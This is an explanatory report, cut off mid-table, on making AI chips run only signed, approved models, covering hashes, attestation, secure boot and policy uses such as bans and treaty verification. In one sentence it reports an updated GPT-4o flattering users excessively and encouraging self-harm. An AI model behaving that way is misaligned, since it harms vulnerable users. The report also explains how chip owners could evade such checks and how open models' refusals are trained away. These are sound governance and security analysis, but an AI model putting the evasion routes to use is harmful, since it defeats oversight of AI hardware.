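# Restricting AI chips to approved models: signed weights, remote attestation and their limits

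## What it means for a chip to run only approved models

A model allowlist is a proposed restriction under which AI chips would run only models approved by an official body, the signing authority. Each chip would enforce the list by checking a cryptographic signature on the model's files, and could also send a remote party evidence that the check is switched on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists the idea among 28 candidate ways to check that countries comply with limits on AI research. Like most checks on how people use chips, it would need considerable research and development before it could be used.

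### Weights, and why nobody can call them back

The models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number for its strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm processes an enormous quantity of text or images and adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. The developer ends up with a set of files containing the weights. The larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion weights, which take up about 65 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary memory stick.

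A developer who keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet can withdraw or replace a model after releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not reverse that release. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But anyone who kept a copy can post it somewhere else.

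(Theft would have the same result. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centers might not withstand the most capable attackers.)

### Why the chip looks like the place to intervene

Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, while using the result takes very little by comparison. By a common rule of thumb, which *DATE-LM* (2025) applies, training a model with N weights takes roughly 6N arithmetic operations for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes, and running the finished model takes roughly 2N. Training therefore takes only about three times as much computation per token, and the rest of the gap comes from the number of tokens, which is far larger in training.

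Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Training costs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A conversation of 1,000 tokens costs about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³, or 2 × 10¹⁴, which is thirty billion times less. Further training on a small dataset of 10 million tokens comes to 6 × 10¹⁸, a millionth of the original bill. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and then N counts just that fraction.)

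OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, took far more computing to train than it needs to run or fine-tune. Training took 2.1 million chip-hours on H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI. A single server with eight H100s would have needed about thirty years. The finished model runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and OpenAI (2025) says in the download notes that one H100 server is enough to fine-tune it.

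The biggest open models still take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They therefore expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mostly from well-resourced actors. Kimi K3, which its Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented as an open model, has 2.8 trillion weights according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Even in a compact format of about four bits per weight, the weights alone fill about eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. That much hardware is far beyond a hobbyist's budget but well within a medium-sized company's.

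In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a gaming card a hobbyist could buy for under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that small open models may look better on benchmarks than in real use. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, with no limit on size, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

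An authority that monitors only large training clusters loses control of a model once copies of its weights circulate, but every copy still needs a chip to run on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and share them worldwide, while hardware is physical and its owner can keep others from using it. A handful of companies design and make the advanced chips, and in 2023 high-end data-center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

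If running a model takes few chips, a few chips outside the scheme are enough to run a forbidden one. Scher makes this point about monitoring what people ask models to do, which would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chip clusters.

### The tools of the check

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns any file, from a one-line note to the 65 gigabytes of gpt-oss-120b, into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

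A digital signature lets anyone check who approved a file and that it is unaltered. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Signing means combining the secret key with the file's hash to produce a value that only the holder of that key could have made, and that anybody can test with the public key. Suppose an authority signs a weights file and somebody later changes a single weight: the test fails. (The signature carries no information about whether the model is safe. It shows that the authority signed, and nothing about how well the authority did its homework.)

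Each check on a chip relies on an earlier one, and the chain starts at the root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds secret keys and that the other security features depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the root of trust on Nvidia's H100 relies on keys that the maker fuses into the chip at the factory.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each layer of software runs only if its signature is valid. When the power comes on, the root of trust checks the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The firmware then checks the next layer, and so on. If an intruder has altered the H100's firmware, the signature check fails and the firmware does not start.

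People outside the building can't see any of this directly, but remote attestation lets them check it. The chip signs a statement of what hardware it is and what software it loaded, and sends it to whoever asked. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Google does something similar to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. In work on international agreements, the party whose chips are being checked is called the prover, and the party that wants the assurance is called the verifier.

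Confidential computing means running a program in a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or alter. A hospital could rent a server from a cloud company, ask for an attestation that the isolated area holds the right program, and only then send its patient records, which the cloud company would be unable to read.

### The ways people change a model

People usually modify the models they download. One way is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Bengio and colleagues mention a developer who fine-tunes a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the result is a new file.

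An adapter gets a similar effect while leaving the original weights alone. It is a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the old ones. In the best-known method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the developer freezes each grid of original weights W₀ and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is the change. As *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) writes it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. *ALTO* (2026) reports that the figure is usually below 1% for a whole model. This is a problem for allowlist designers because adding B and A can change the model's behavior while the approved file on the chip stays identical to the last bit.

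Quantization stores weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, much like rounding 0.7312 to 0.73. OpenAI stores over 90% of gpt-oss-120b's weights at 4.25 bits each. At 16 bits per weight, the model would take up about 234 gigabytes and need three 80-gigabyte chips instead of one. Quantizing a finished model changes nearly every number in the file but may hardly change the model's answers.

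Any model that someone makes by altering another, whether by fine-tuning, by quantization or by merging two models' weights into one, is a derivative.

### Reporting, allowing, banning and protecting

Four arrangements have similar names and use much of the same hardware, so people can easily mistake a promise of one for a promise of another. Suppose a data center's owner loads a model the authority has approved, then one it has banned, then one it has never examined.

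| Arrangement | Approved model | Banned model | Unexamined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Runs; chip records it | Runs; chip records it | Runs; chip records it |
| Allowlist | Runs | Chip refuses | Chip refuses |
| Blocklist | Runs | Chip refuses | Runs |
| Weight protection | Runs | Runs | Runs |

If a chip only reports its activity, someone still has to act on the evidence. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss chips that log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. They are warier of checks that can also enforce rules, and suggest that several parties should have to agree before anyone uses one that way.

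A chip with an allowlist checks that a model is approved before running it. This makes it a compliance-locked chip, the general term for one that blocks work that breaks a set of rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a stricter version, in which a verifier approves each job in advance and the chip runs a job only with a valid signature for it. Offline licensing is cruder, because the chip can run any model while it has a valid permit. The chip loses some or all of its function unless it regularly receives a new signed permit. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a version in which the chip's own operations use up the permit.

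If chips block banned models by recognizing their hashes, an evader can change one weight and the file will no longer match the blocklist. An allowlist would refuse the altered file, but it would also refuse honest users' harmless changes. Scher leans toward the allowlist for a different reason. Testers have trouble establishing what a model cannot do, so it is hard to conclude that a model is safe just because nobody has yet found it dangerous.

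Weight protection is meant to keep a developer's model weights secret. The developer encrypts the weights and arranges for the key to reach only chips that pass attestation. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a system named DistilLock, which runs a company's private model in a sealed area of the customer's own device without exposing the weights. Weight protection could prevent thefts, and therefore some uncontrolled copies, but it doesn't limit what else the device runs. A chip maker can therefore truthfully advertise "secure model execution" on hardware that would accept any model.

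### What the phone does, and where the comparison breaks

The iPhone is a familiar example of hardware that accepts only approved software. According to CNAS, on-chip mechanisms prevent unauthorized applications from being installed, and a security module called the Secure Enclave ensures that only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on the device. The hardware checks for a signature that indicates approval and rejects software that fails the check, and a model allowlist would work the same way.

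A phone that runs only approved apps is checking programs, but a model's weights are data. An accelerator runs almost any program its owner writes, and that program reads the weights. Weights are therefore more like the photos on a phone. The phone checks the photo app, and the app then opens any picture. To make a phone display only approved pictures, Apple would have to put a check inside every app that can display one and block every app that lacks the check. Restricting a chip to approved models would likewise require a check inside every program that can run a model and a way to block those without it, yet customers buy these chips because they can program them freely.

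Scher identifies digital rights management as the closest precedent. It uses cryptographic checks meant to stop people from copying or playing films, music and software without permission, and Scher notes that its track record is poor.

### What a working scheme has to do

Designers of such a scheme must first decide its purpose, since a scheme that keeps amateurs from running a dangerous open-weight model can be much weaker than one that binds a government with its own chip engineers. They then need to specify the whole check, from power-on to refusal, and estimate how long it would hold against an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. The chip also has to recognize approved models. Comparing hashes takes little computation, but a quantized copy has a different hash from the original, so someone must decide when an altered copy still counts as the approved model. The test would be for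 functional equivalence, which means that two models behave the same under a stated measure and within a stated tolerance. The scheme must also cover the programs that use the weights, or an approved file could be used in an unapproved computation.

Restricting chips to approved models is as much an institutional task as a technical one. An authority must sign approvals, protect the signing key, and be able to revoke an approval so that chips stop accepting the model. It also needs a way to approve fine-tuned and newly trained models, or chips will be limited to the models approved when the rule takes effect. Policymakers must also decide how to handle researchers who routinely alter weights and chips that the rule does not cover, and they must get states and chip makers to agree to the scheme.

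## Who has proposed such restrictions and what they are meant to stop

A list of approved models could serve at least three purposes, and a design that suits one may be useless for another. The list could keep criminals from running open models with their safeguards removed. It could enforce a national ban, such as the ban on Chinese models that US officials have discussed. It could also let rival governments show each other that they deploy only models that have passed an evaluation. Most researchers in this area have this last purpose in mind.

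Which models a chip should refuse depends on which of these purposes the restriction serves. The answer differs for Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen for customer support, and one of them summarizes about 250,000 support cases.

| Model | Stop harmful copies | Ban Chinese models | Deploy only evaluated models |
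|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen as Alibaba released it | Run | Refuse | Run, if it passed |
| Qwen fine-tuned for customer support | Run | Refuse | Depends on whether the evaluation covers it |
| Qwen with its safeguards removed | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A new American model that nobody has tested | Run | Run | Refuse |

Everyone agrees that the chips should block the copy without safeguards. But a designer whose only rule is "keep out unsafe models" will not be able to decide whether to allow the customer support model.

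### Altered copies of open models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of doing this to the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, at a few thousand dollars of computing. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that this model could build complete cyber exploits (working code for breaking into a system) by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release five months earlier because of the danger.

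Here an allowlist would have to stop criminals and small groups. They can rent a server and follow instructions for fine-tuning, but few of them can open up a chip and read out its keys, so the protection on each chip could be fairly modest. Covering enough chips is harder, because an attacker needs only one working copy of a model on one chip outside the scheme. The check also has to act before the model runs, because an audit that finds the forbidden model a month later will not much deter someone who robs banks from another country.

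A 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models) refuse to load a model's weights unless the model comes with a certificate showing that it met some safety standard. The post compares this to the certificates that websites use. A certificate authority signs a statement about the site, the browser checks the signature, and the visitor gets a warning if the check fails.

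The comparison with website certificates fits the technical mechanism better than it fits what a signature would mean. An ordinary certificate shows that the holder controls the web address and lets the browser encrypt the connection, so a fraudulent shop can get one as easily as an honest shop. The author recognizes part of this difficulty, noting that engineers know how to encrypt data reliably but nobody has a conclusive way to establish that a model is safe. The chip also has a conflict of interest that the browser doesn't, because a criminal who owns a GPU wants it to load a bad model, whereas a website visitor wants the browser to warn about a bad site.

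The proposal is to check integrity as a stand-in for safety. If developers generally release their models with decent safeguards, the chip could accept the files as published and reject variants fine-tuned for harm. A chip can't tell why a model was fine-tuned, so in practice it would reject every altered version. That is far easier than judging safety, and it would stop the attack that costs a few thousand dollars. But it would also reject Airbnb's support model and accept any model released with weak safeguards.

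(In late September and early October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese tool for testing computer defenses, which ran on a DeepSeek model. If that was the model as DeepSeek released it, an integrity check would have let it through.)

The author leaves open who would issue the certificates, what would happen to researchers and hobbyists with harmless fine-tuned models, and why Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, would agree to limit what its customers can run. As a concession to the researchers and hobbyists, the author suggests applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could seriously help with catastrophic misuse.

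This concession is hard to put into practice. A file that is on no list may be a student's small model, which the rule exempts, or a powerful model with a few weights changed. The chip would need some way to tell the two apart when neither is on a list. It could easily measure size, but size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and small models keep getting better.

The author proposes putting the check in CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs use its GPUs. New GPUs tend to work only with recent versions of CUDA, so Nvidia could add the check to the next version, and people who avoided it by staying on older chips would pay more to run a big model. One commenter on the forum preferred to build the check into the chip itself, as Apple does. Because CUDA's code is not public, the author built a proof of concept on a security feature of AMD's processors. The author thinks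 the economic obstacles are larger than the technical ones.

Two years earlier, in May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for a similar-sounding measure, trusted computing on AI chips. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, and a developer could encrypt the weights so that only GPUs belonging to authorized parties could decrypt them. This would protect the weights from theft, whereas an allowlist would restrict which models a chip can run. Under OpenAI's proposal, a stolen copy of the encrypted file would be useless, but if a thief somehow got the decrypted weights, any chip could run them, including the authorized ones.

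OpenAI warned in 2024 that the technology was young and that the equivalent features on ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. Some Nvidia GPUs now have the feature, and replies to the forum post mention a company, Tinfoil, that uses it to host open models such as Kimi K3 without being able to read customers' conversations. The service is for people who want privacy, and the chips can still run any model.

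### A ban on Chinese models

In June 2026 the US government showed how easily it can stop a model that the developer hosts. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

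A letter like that does not affect models people have already downloaded. The following month, after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the Trump administration reportedly began reconsidering a ban on Chinese models. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. Officials were already considering milder measures. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios reporting, describes a mix of regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using the models without forbidding it.

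The government also has the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that American firms may not supply without a license. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding those firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing them might not have achieved much, since Zhipu is already on the list and anyone can still download its model. Khawam thinks export controls can reduce the risk from open models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

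The US government's actual restrictions are narrower. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Even so, China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and an abuse of national security, in a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

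By late November there was still no general ban. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reported that officials were discussing a rule that would require companies like Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. The House committees want to go further. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that would record what AI a product contains.

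Meanwhile, Chinese models have become harder to displace. In October, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many developers' models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

All of these measures apply to companies and contracts, not chips. Somebody might want a chip-level restriction because these models can be used without a sale or shipment that a government could block. Airbnb runs its copies of Qwen on American infrastructure, and neither it nor DoorDash (another company the committees examined) had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. When the model is just a file on a server, the last place to block it is the chip that runs it.

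Most of the users a ban would have to stop are ordinary companies with lawyers. If Congress made it illegal to run Qwen, Airbnb would presumably stop using it without any technical restriction. The harder problem would be companies that broke the law without knowing it. As the House committees point out, someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, leaving a buyer several steps down the line with no idea where it came from. An allowlist would help because an unlisted model wouldn't run even if it had been renamed.

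It would also shift the hard problem of tracing a model's origins to the signing authority. A startup could fine-tune Qwen, call the result its own work, and apply for approval. If the authority failed to trace the model to Qwen and signed it, every chip in the country would accept the signature.

How strict the lock has to be depends on which reason for a ban matters most. The committees worry about commercial dependence, and compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. A lock that some people could get around would be enough to prevent such dependence, since a few thousand hobbyists running Qwen at home don't make an economy dependent on Alibaba. The committees also worry about hacking, but a lock on American chips does much less to prevent that, because the attacker can be anywhere.

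### Assurance between rival governments

In their study of how states could verify an agreement on AI, Baker and colleagues use the example of the United States and China agreeing to deploy powerful models only after someone has evaluated the risks to international security and judged them manageable. The potential cheat in this case is a government, perhaps helped by all its domestic companies. It owns the chips, employs people who can take them apart, and may have made some of them. A lock that would defeat a criminal gang might hold off such a government for only a few weeks.

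A government, on the other hand, has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A single server running a copy of gpt-oss-120b without its safeguards would fall far below that scale, but it is exactly what the forum post's proposal is meant to stop. So the two proposals can sound similar, but they cover almost entirely different uses.

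Baker and colleagues also design for rules in general rather than for an allowlist in particular. They argue that much of the work is the same under any rule, because verifiers have to find out which models, data and code the chips used and then run the agreed tests on them. They divide the problem into checking that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these checks, including features inside the chips, devices attached to them (such as the proposed FlexHEG hardware) and protection for whistleblowers.

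A tamper-proof, compliance-locked chip has an on-chip layer that can also block jobs. It has to identify each job, check it against a rule, and stop if the job doesn't comply. The rule can be replaced, so the same hardware could block models that aren't on a list, training runs above a certain size, or any job without a permit. Most published designs are general compliance platforms of this sort, and an allowlist is one rule that somebody could load into them.

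This generality is attractive when nobody knows what an agreement will say. It also lets whoever can change the rule repurpose the hardware, which is one reason Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement.

Without the tamper-proofing, the chip's owner could remove the rule. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proofing among the unsolved problems. They want researchers to develop open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and on-chip tamper-proofing, and chip makers to adopt them. Insecure chips already in use might need replacing. Until there is substantial progress, Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the checks on and beside the chips.

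*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress toward AI that is much smarter than people. The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but it would let people keep running almost all existing models. By an estimate the paper cites, gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, five times the limit. People could keep using it under the treaty, although no one could train another model with that much computation.

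Chip monitoring under this proposal starts by distinguishing between running existing models and training new ones. An allowlist for this purpose could be simple, because it would only have to record which models existed when the agreement began, and no one would have to judge whether they were safe. It would also catch someone running a model they had trained in secret, which a search for forbidden training might miss.

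The proposal would do little about altered copies, which it isn't meant to stop. Fine-tuning a large model on a small dataset takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, as calculated earlier, which is less than a thousandth of the lower threshold. If the thresholds apply to each run separately, anyone could remove a model's safeguards without asking for approval.

### Refusing a model or catching it afterwards

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes the clearest alternative to blocking unapproved models. Its system, meant for agreements between rival states, would try to catch anyone who ran an unapproved model but wouldn't prevent them from running it. One of its sample rules is an allowlist, which would require states to get each AI system approved before deploying it, even for internal use. Approval might depend on passing a standard set of tests.

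In rough outline, simple devices called network taps copy the data passing between the servers in a data center and compute hashes of it. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the prover keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover must feed the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment, which reveals only whether the rules were kept. If the prover has since altered the data, the hashes won't match.

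This has practical advantages over a lock. Engineers could attach the taps to existing chips instead of developing new ones that both sides trust. The aim is to have the system running in weeks or months for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The data center would still need guards, sensors and inspections, because the author doesn't believe that anyone will soon make hardware that can withstand a capable government with unsupervised access to it.

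The argument for being satisfied with detection comes from a model in cryptography called the covert adversary, someone who will cheat only if they can probably get away with it. Let p be the chance of getting caught, C the cost of getting caught and G the gain from cheating. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G

Checking a small share of records can make detection likely if the cheating goes on long enough. Suppose a verifier checks one record in a thousand at random, and a record of a forbidden model always reveals the violation. A government that used an unapproved model for a single request would escape detection 99.9% of the time. After 1,000 requests, the chance of detection would be about 63%, and after 5,000 it would be over 99%. Since a secretly deployed model may answer millions of requests, even sparse checking should find it.

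The weak term in the inequality is C. A state in a treaty has a lot to lose, because the other side may retaliate or start racing again. For a criminal in another country, C may be close to zero, and then no amount of checking will make the inequality hold. Detection also comes too late if the first use does the damage. Relying on detection therefore seems to me a reasonable policy for governments that deploy models on a large scale, but a poor one for stripped-down copies of open models, which the chip would have to refuse to run.

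Mistakes also have different consequences under the two approaches. A hash can fail to match because of cheating, a fault in the evaluation software, or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in memory. Under the draft's scheme, a mismatch starts an inquiry, and both sides would need to agree beforehand on how to tell cheating from malfunction. Otherwise, a cheater could blame every mismatch on a glitch. On a chip that refuses to run unapproved models, the same flipped bit would stop a hospital or bank from loading its approved model.

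According to the draft, the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as fraud or a covert influence campaign. The taps might catch this because they record the model's inputs and outputs. A lock that checks only the weights would not catch it, because the model is on the approved list.

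## How a chip would check a model, from power-on to refusal

A chip that refuses unapproved models would need an unbroken chain of checks from power-on until the model starts running. Nvidia's data-center chips already perform the early checks, though Nvidia built those checks to keep customers' data and models secret. The later checks exist only as proposals and research prototypes.

Suppose a company has a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and wants to run an approved model with a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 1 terabyte (TB). Each chip has 183 gigabytes (GB) of usable memory, so the model fits if the company splits it across all eight.

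### Starting the chip

Nvidia has published little about how its chips start up. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the process for the H100 from intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. A small security processor on the chip starts first. The driver, the server software that operates the chip, then sends it more firmware, and the security processor checks Nvidia's signature on each piece before launching it.

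A valid signature at this stage proves that Nvidia approved the firmware, but not that the firmware contains an allowlist check. If Nvidia added the check in next year's version, this year's version would still have a valid signature, and an owner could reinstall it to remove the check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the remedy, rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects older firmware.

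### Measuring the software

An inference program on the server's main processor (the CPU), not the chip's firmware, opens the model file and passes the weights to the chip through the driver. The chain of checks therefore has to include the CPU as well. Nvidia's confidential computing also depends on the CPU, because it works only with a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the CPU encrypts so that even the server's operating system can't read it.

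The hardware measures the software that starts inside the virtual machine by hashing it and keeping the hash for a later report. Measuring doesn't block anything. If the company deletes the allowlist check from the driver, the hash changes, but the altered driver still runs. For the measurement to work as a restriction, somebody has to withhold something the company needs, such as a permit or a decryption key, until the hash matches an approved one.

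A matching hash shows which program started, but not whether the program is sound. An approved inference program might have a debugging command that lets the company swap the weights after the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends letting every party read the source code of such programs. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file, so outsiders can confirm that the approved hash belongs to the code they read.

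The program's hash doesn't identify the model either, since one loading program can serve many models. (For Pattern Labs and Anthropic this is an advantage, because they want to keep weights secret and a general-purpose loader rarely needs changing.)

### Finding the weights and hashing them

A chip's memory stores weights, customers' messages and half-finished results all as numbers. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator declare, with each job, whether it is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights. System software would then compare the declaration with the program's code and the chip's activity. In training, for instance, chips regularly combine their results, which moves data in a recognizable pattern. An operator could still try to disguise an unapproved model as something else, such as a very long input, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved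 problem.

Checking a model is easier if the inference program also needs approval. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an open-source server program that hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the attestation. A verifier can read the program to decide whether to trust the hash. If the company could substitute its own program, it might hash the approved file and then run a different one. A chip that used this method to accept only approved models would therefore also have to reject unapproved inference programs, and customers who write their own would need approval for every new version.

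An ordinary hash such as SHA-256 is awkward for a 1 TB file. It processes the file in order, so one processor core has to do all the work, and checking any part later means hashing the whole file again. A hash tree avoids both problems. It splits the file into blocks called leaves and hashes each one, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one 32-byte hash remains, called the root. The authority signs only the root. To check a leaf, the chip combines the leaf's hash with one other hash from each level of the tree and checks whether the result matches the root.

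| Leaf size | Number of leaves | Size of all leaf hashes | Extra hashes needed to check one leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 KB | 244 million | 7.8 GB | 28 |
| 1 MiB | 954,000 | 31 MB | 20 |

The calculation for the first row is

10¹² bytes ÷ 4,096 bytes × 32 bytes ≈ 7.8 × 10⁹ bytes

With small leaves, the chip can check a piece of the model just before using it, but the hashes add 7.8 GB of data, almost 1 GB for each of the eight chips. With large leaves, the hashes take up hardly any room, but the chip has to fetch a whole mebibyte before it can verify any of it.

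Loading a 1 TB model takes time even without an allowlist. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured encrypted transfers to a B200 at about 10 GB per second. If eight chips each received 125 GB at that rate at the same time, loading would take 12.5 seconds. Sending the whole model over a single link would take 100 seconds. They also found that one CPU core can apply AES-GCM, a method that encrypts data and detects tampering, at up to 13.9 GB per second. At that rate, one core would take 72 seconds to process the whole model.

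They didn't measure hashing, which is slower on most processors. If a core with built-in SHA-256 instructions hashes 2 GB per second, a single hash of the whole file would take 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes. With a hash tree, 32 cores could share the work and finish in about 16 seconds, provided the disks could supply the data that fast. That delay is small for a model that will run for days, but a company that switches models every few minutes would notice it.

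### Accepting or refusing the model

Next, the chip verifies the authority's signature on the root, which takes almost no time compared with the hashing. A valid signature proves that the authority approved these exact weights at some point, but it doesn't show whether that approval has since been withdrawn.

If the weights have no valid signature, the inference program could exit, but that refusal would be only as strong as the protection on the program. Withholding the keys for the chip's encrypted link to the CPU might work better. In confidential mode, Nvidia's chips already release those keys only after attestation succeeds, according to Asad and Grunseid. A future version could also wait for a valid signature on the weights, which the CPU would have hashed by then.

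Confidential mode is currently optional, though. Gu and colleagues found that the setting can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and that a change takes effect at the next reset. An owner could avoid the check by switching the mode off, and then run any model. To enforce an allowlist, the chip maker would have to make the mode permanent.

*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a working system that lets manufacturers restrict consumer devices to the models they installed. The system hides a watermark, a pattern of small adjustments, in the model's weights. A protected part of the device checks for the watermark from time to time and blocks the model unless it recovers the complete pattern.

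The repeated checks matter because a chip can load an approved model and run a different one. Accelerators constantly move weights between memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic, and *SILK* (2026) points out that someone who can tamper with the memory could change the weights after the loading check. The SILK system builds small checks into the weights and tests them as the weights arrive. On a model with half a billion weights, this added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more conventional method, though the checking circuits took up 28% more area. Building in the checks alters the weights slightly, so the authority would have to sign the altered version.

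### Reporting to someone outside

To find out what the server is running, a verifier sends it a nonce, a random number that hasn't been used before. The chip puts the nonce and the hashes of its firmware into a report, then signs the report. On the H100, the signing key is derived from keys fused into the chip at the factory. The CPU signs a similar report covering the software in the virtual machine and, if the inference program adds it, the hash of the weights. Without the nonce, the company could resend an old report after changing what the server runs.

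A correct report proves that hardware with a genuine key signed those hashes after the verifier sent the nonce. If somebody has physically extracted a key, that hardware may be an ordinary laptop instead of the chip. The report also doesn't cover the other chips in the building or what this chip does later.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to confirm that the approved firmware stays in place between reports. A verifier could send challenges at random times and demand quick answers. The chip could have a counter, which nobody can turn back, of the clock cycles it runs without properly signed firmware. Electricity meters could help confirm that the chip had stayed on throughout, since a restart could have let the owner swap the firmware.

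(There is a way to prove which model produced an answer without trusting the chip, a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, it slows the model down by several orders of magnitude, which rules it out for everyday use.)

### Where to put the check

Designers could put the check in the driver, in the chip's firmware, in a separate processor beside the chip, or in circuits spread across the chip. The choice determines which protections an owner would have to defeat to bypass the check and how long it would take before the check was ready to use.

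| Location | What the owner has to defeat | Can it see the weights? | What deployment requires |
|---|---|---|---|
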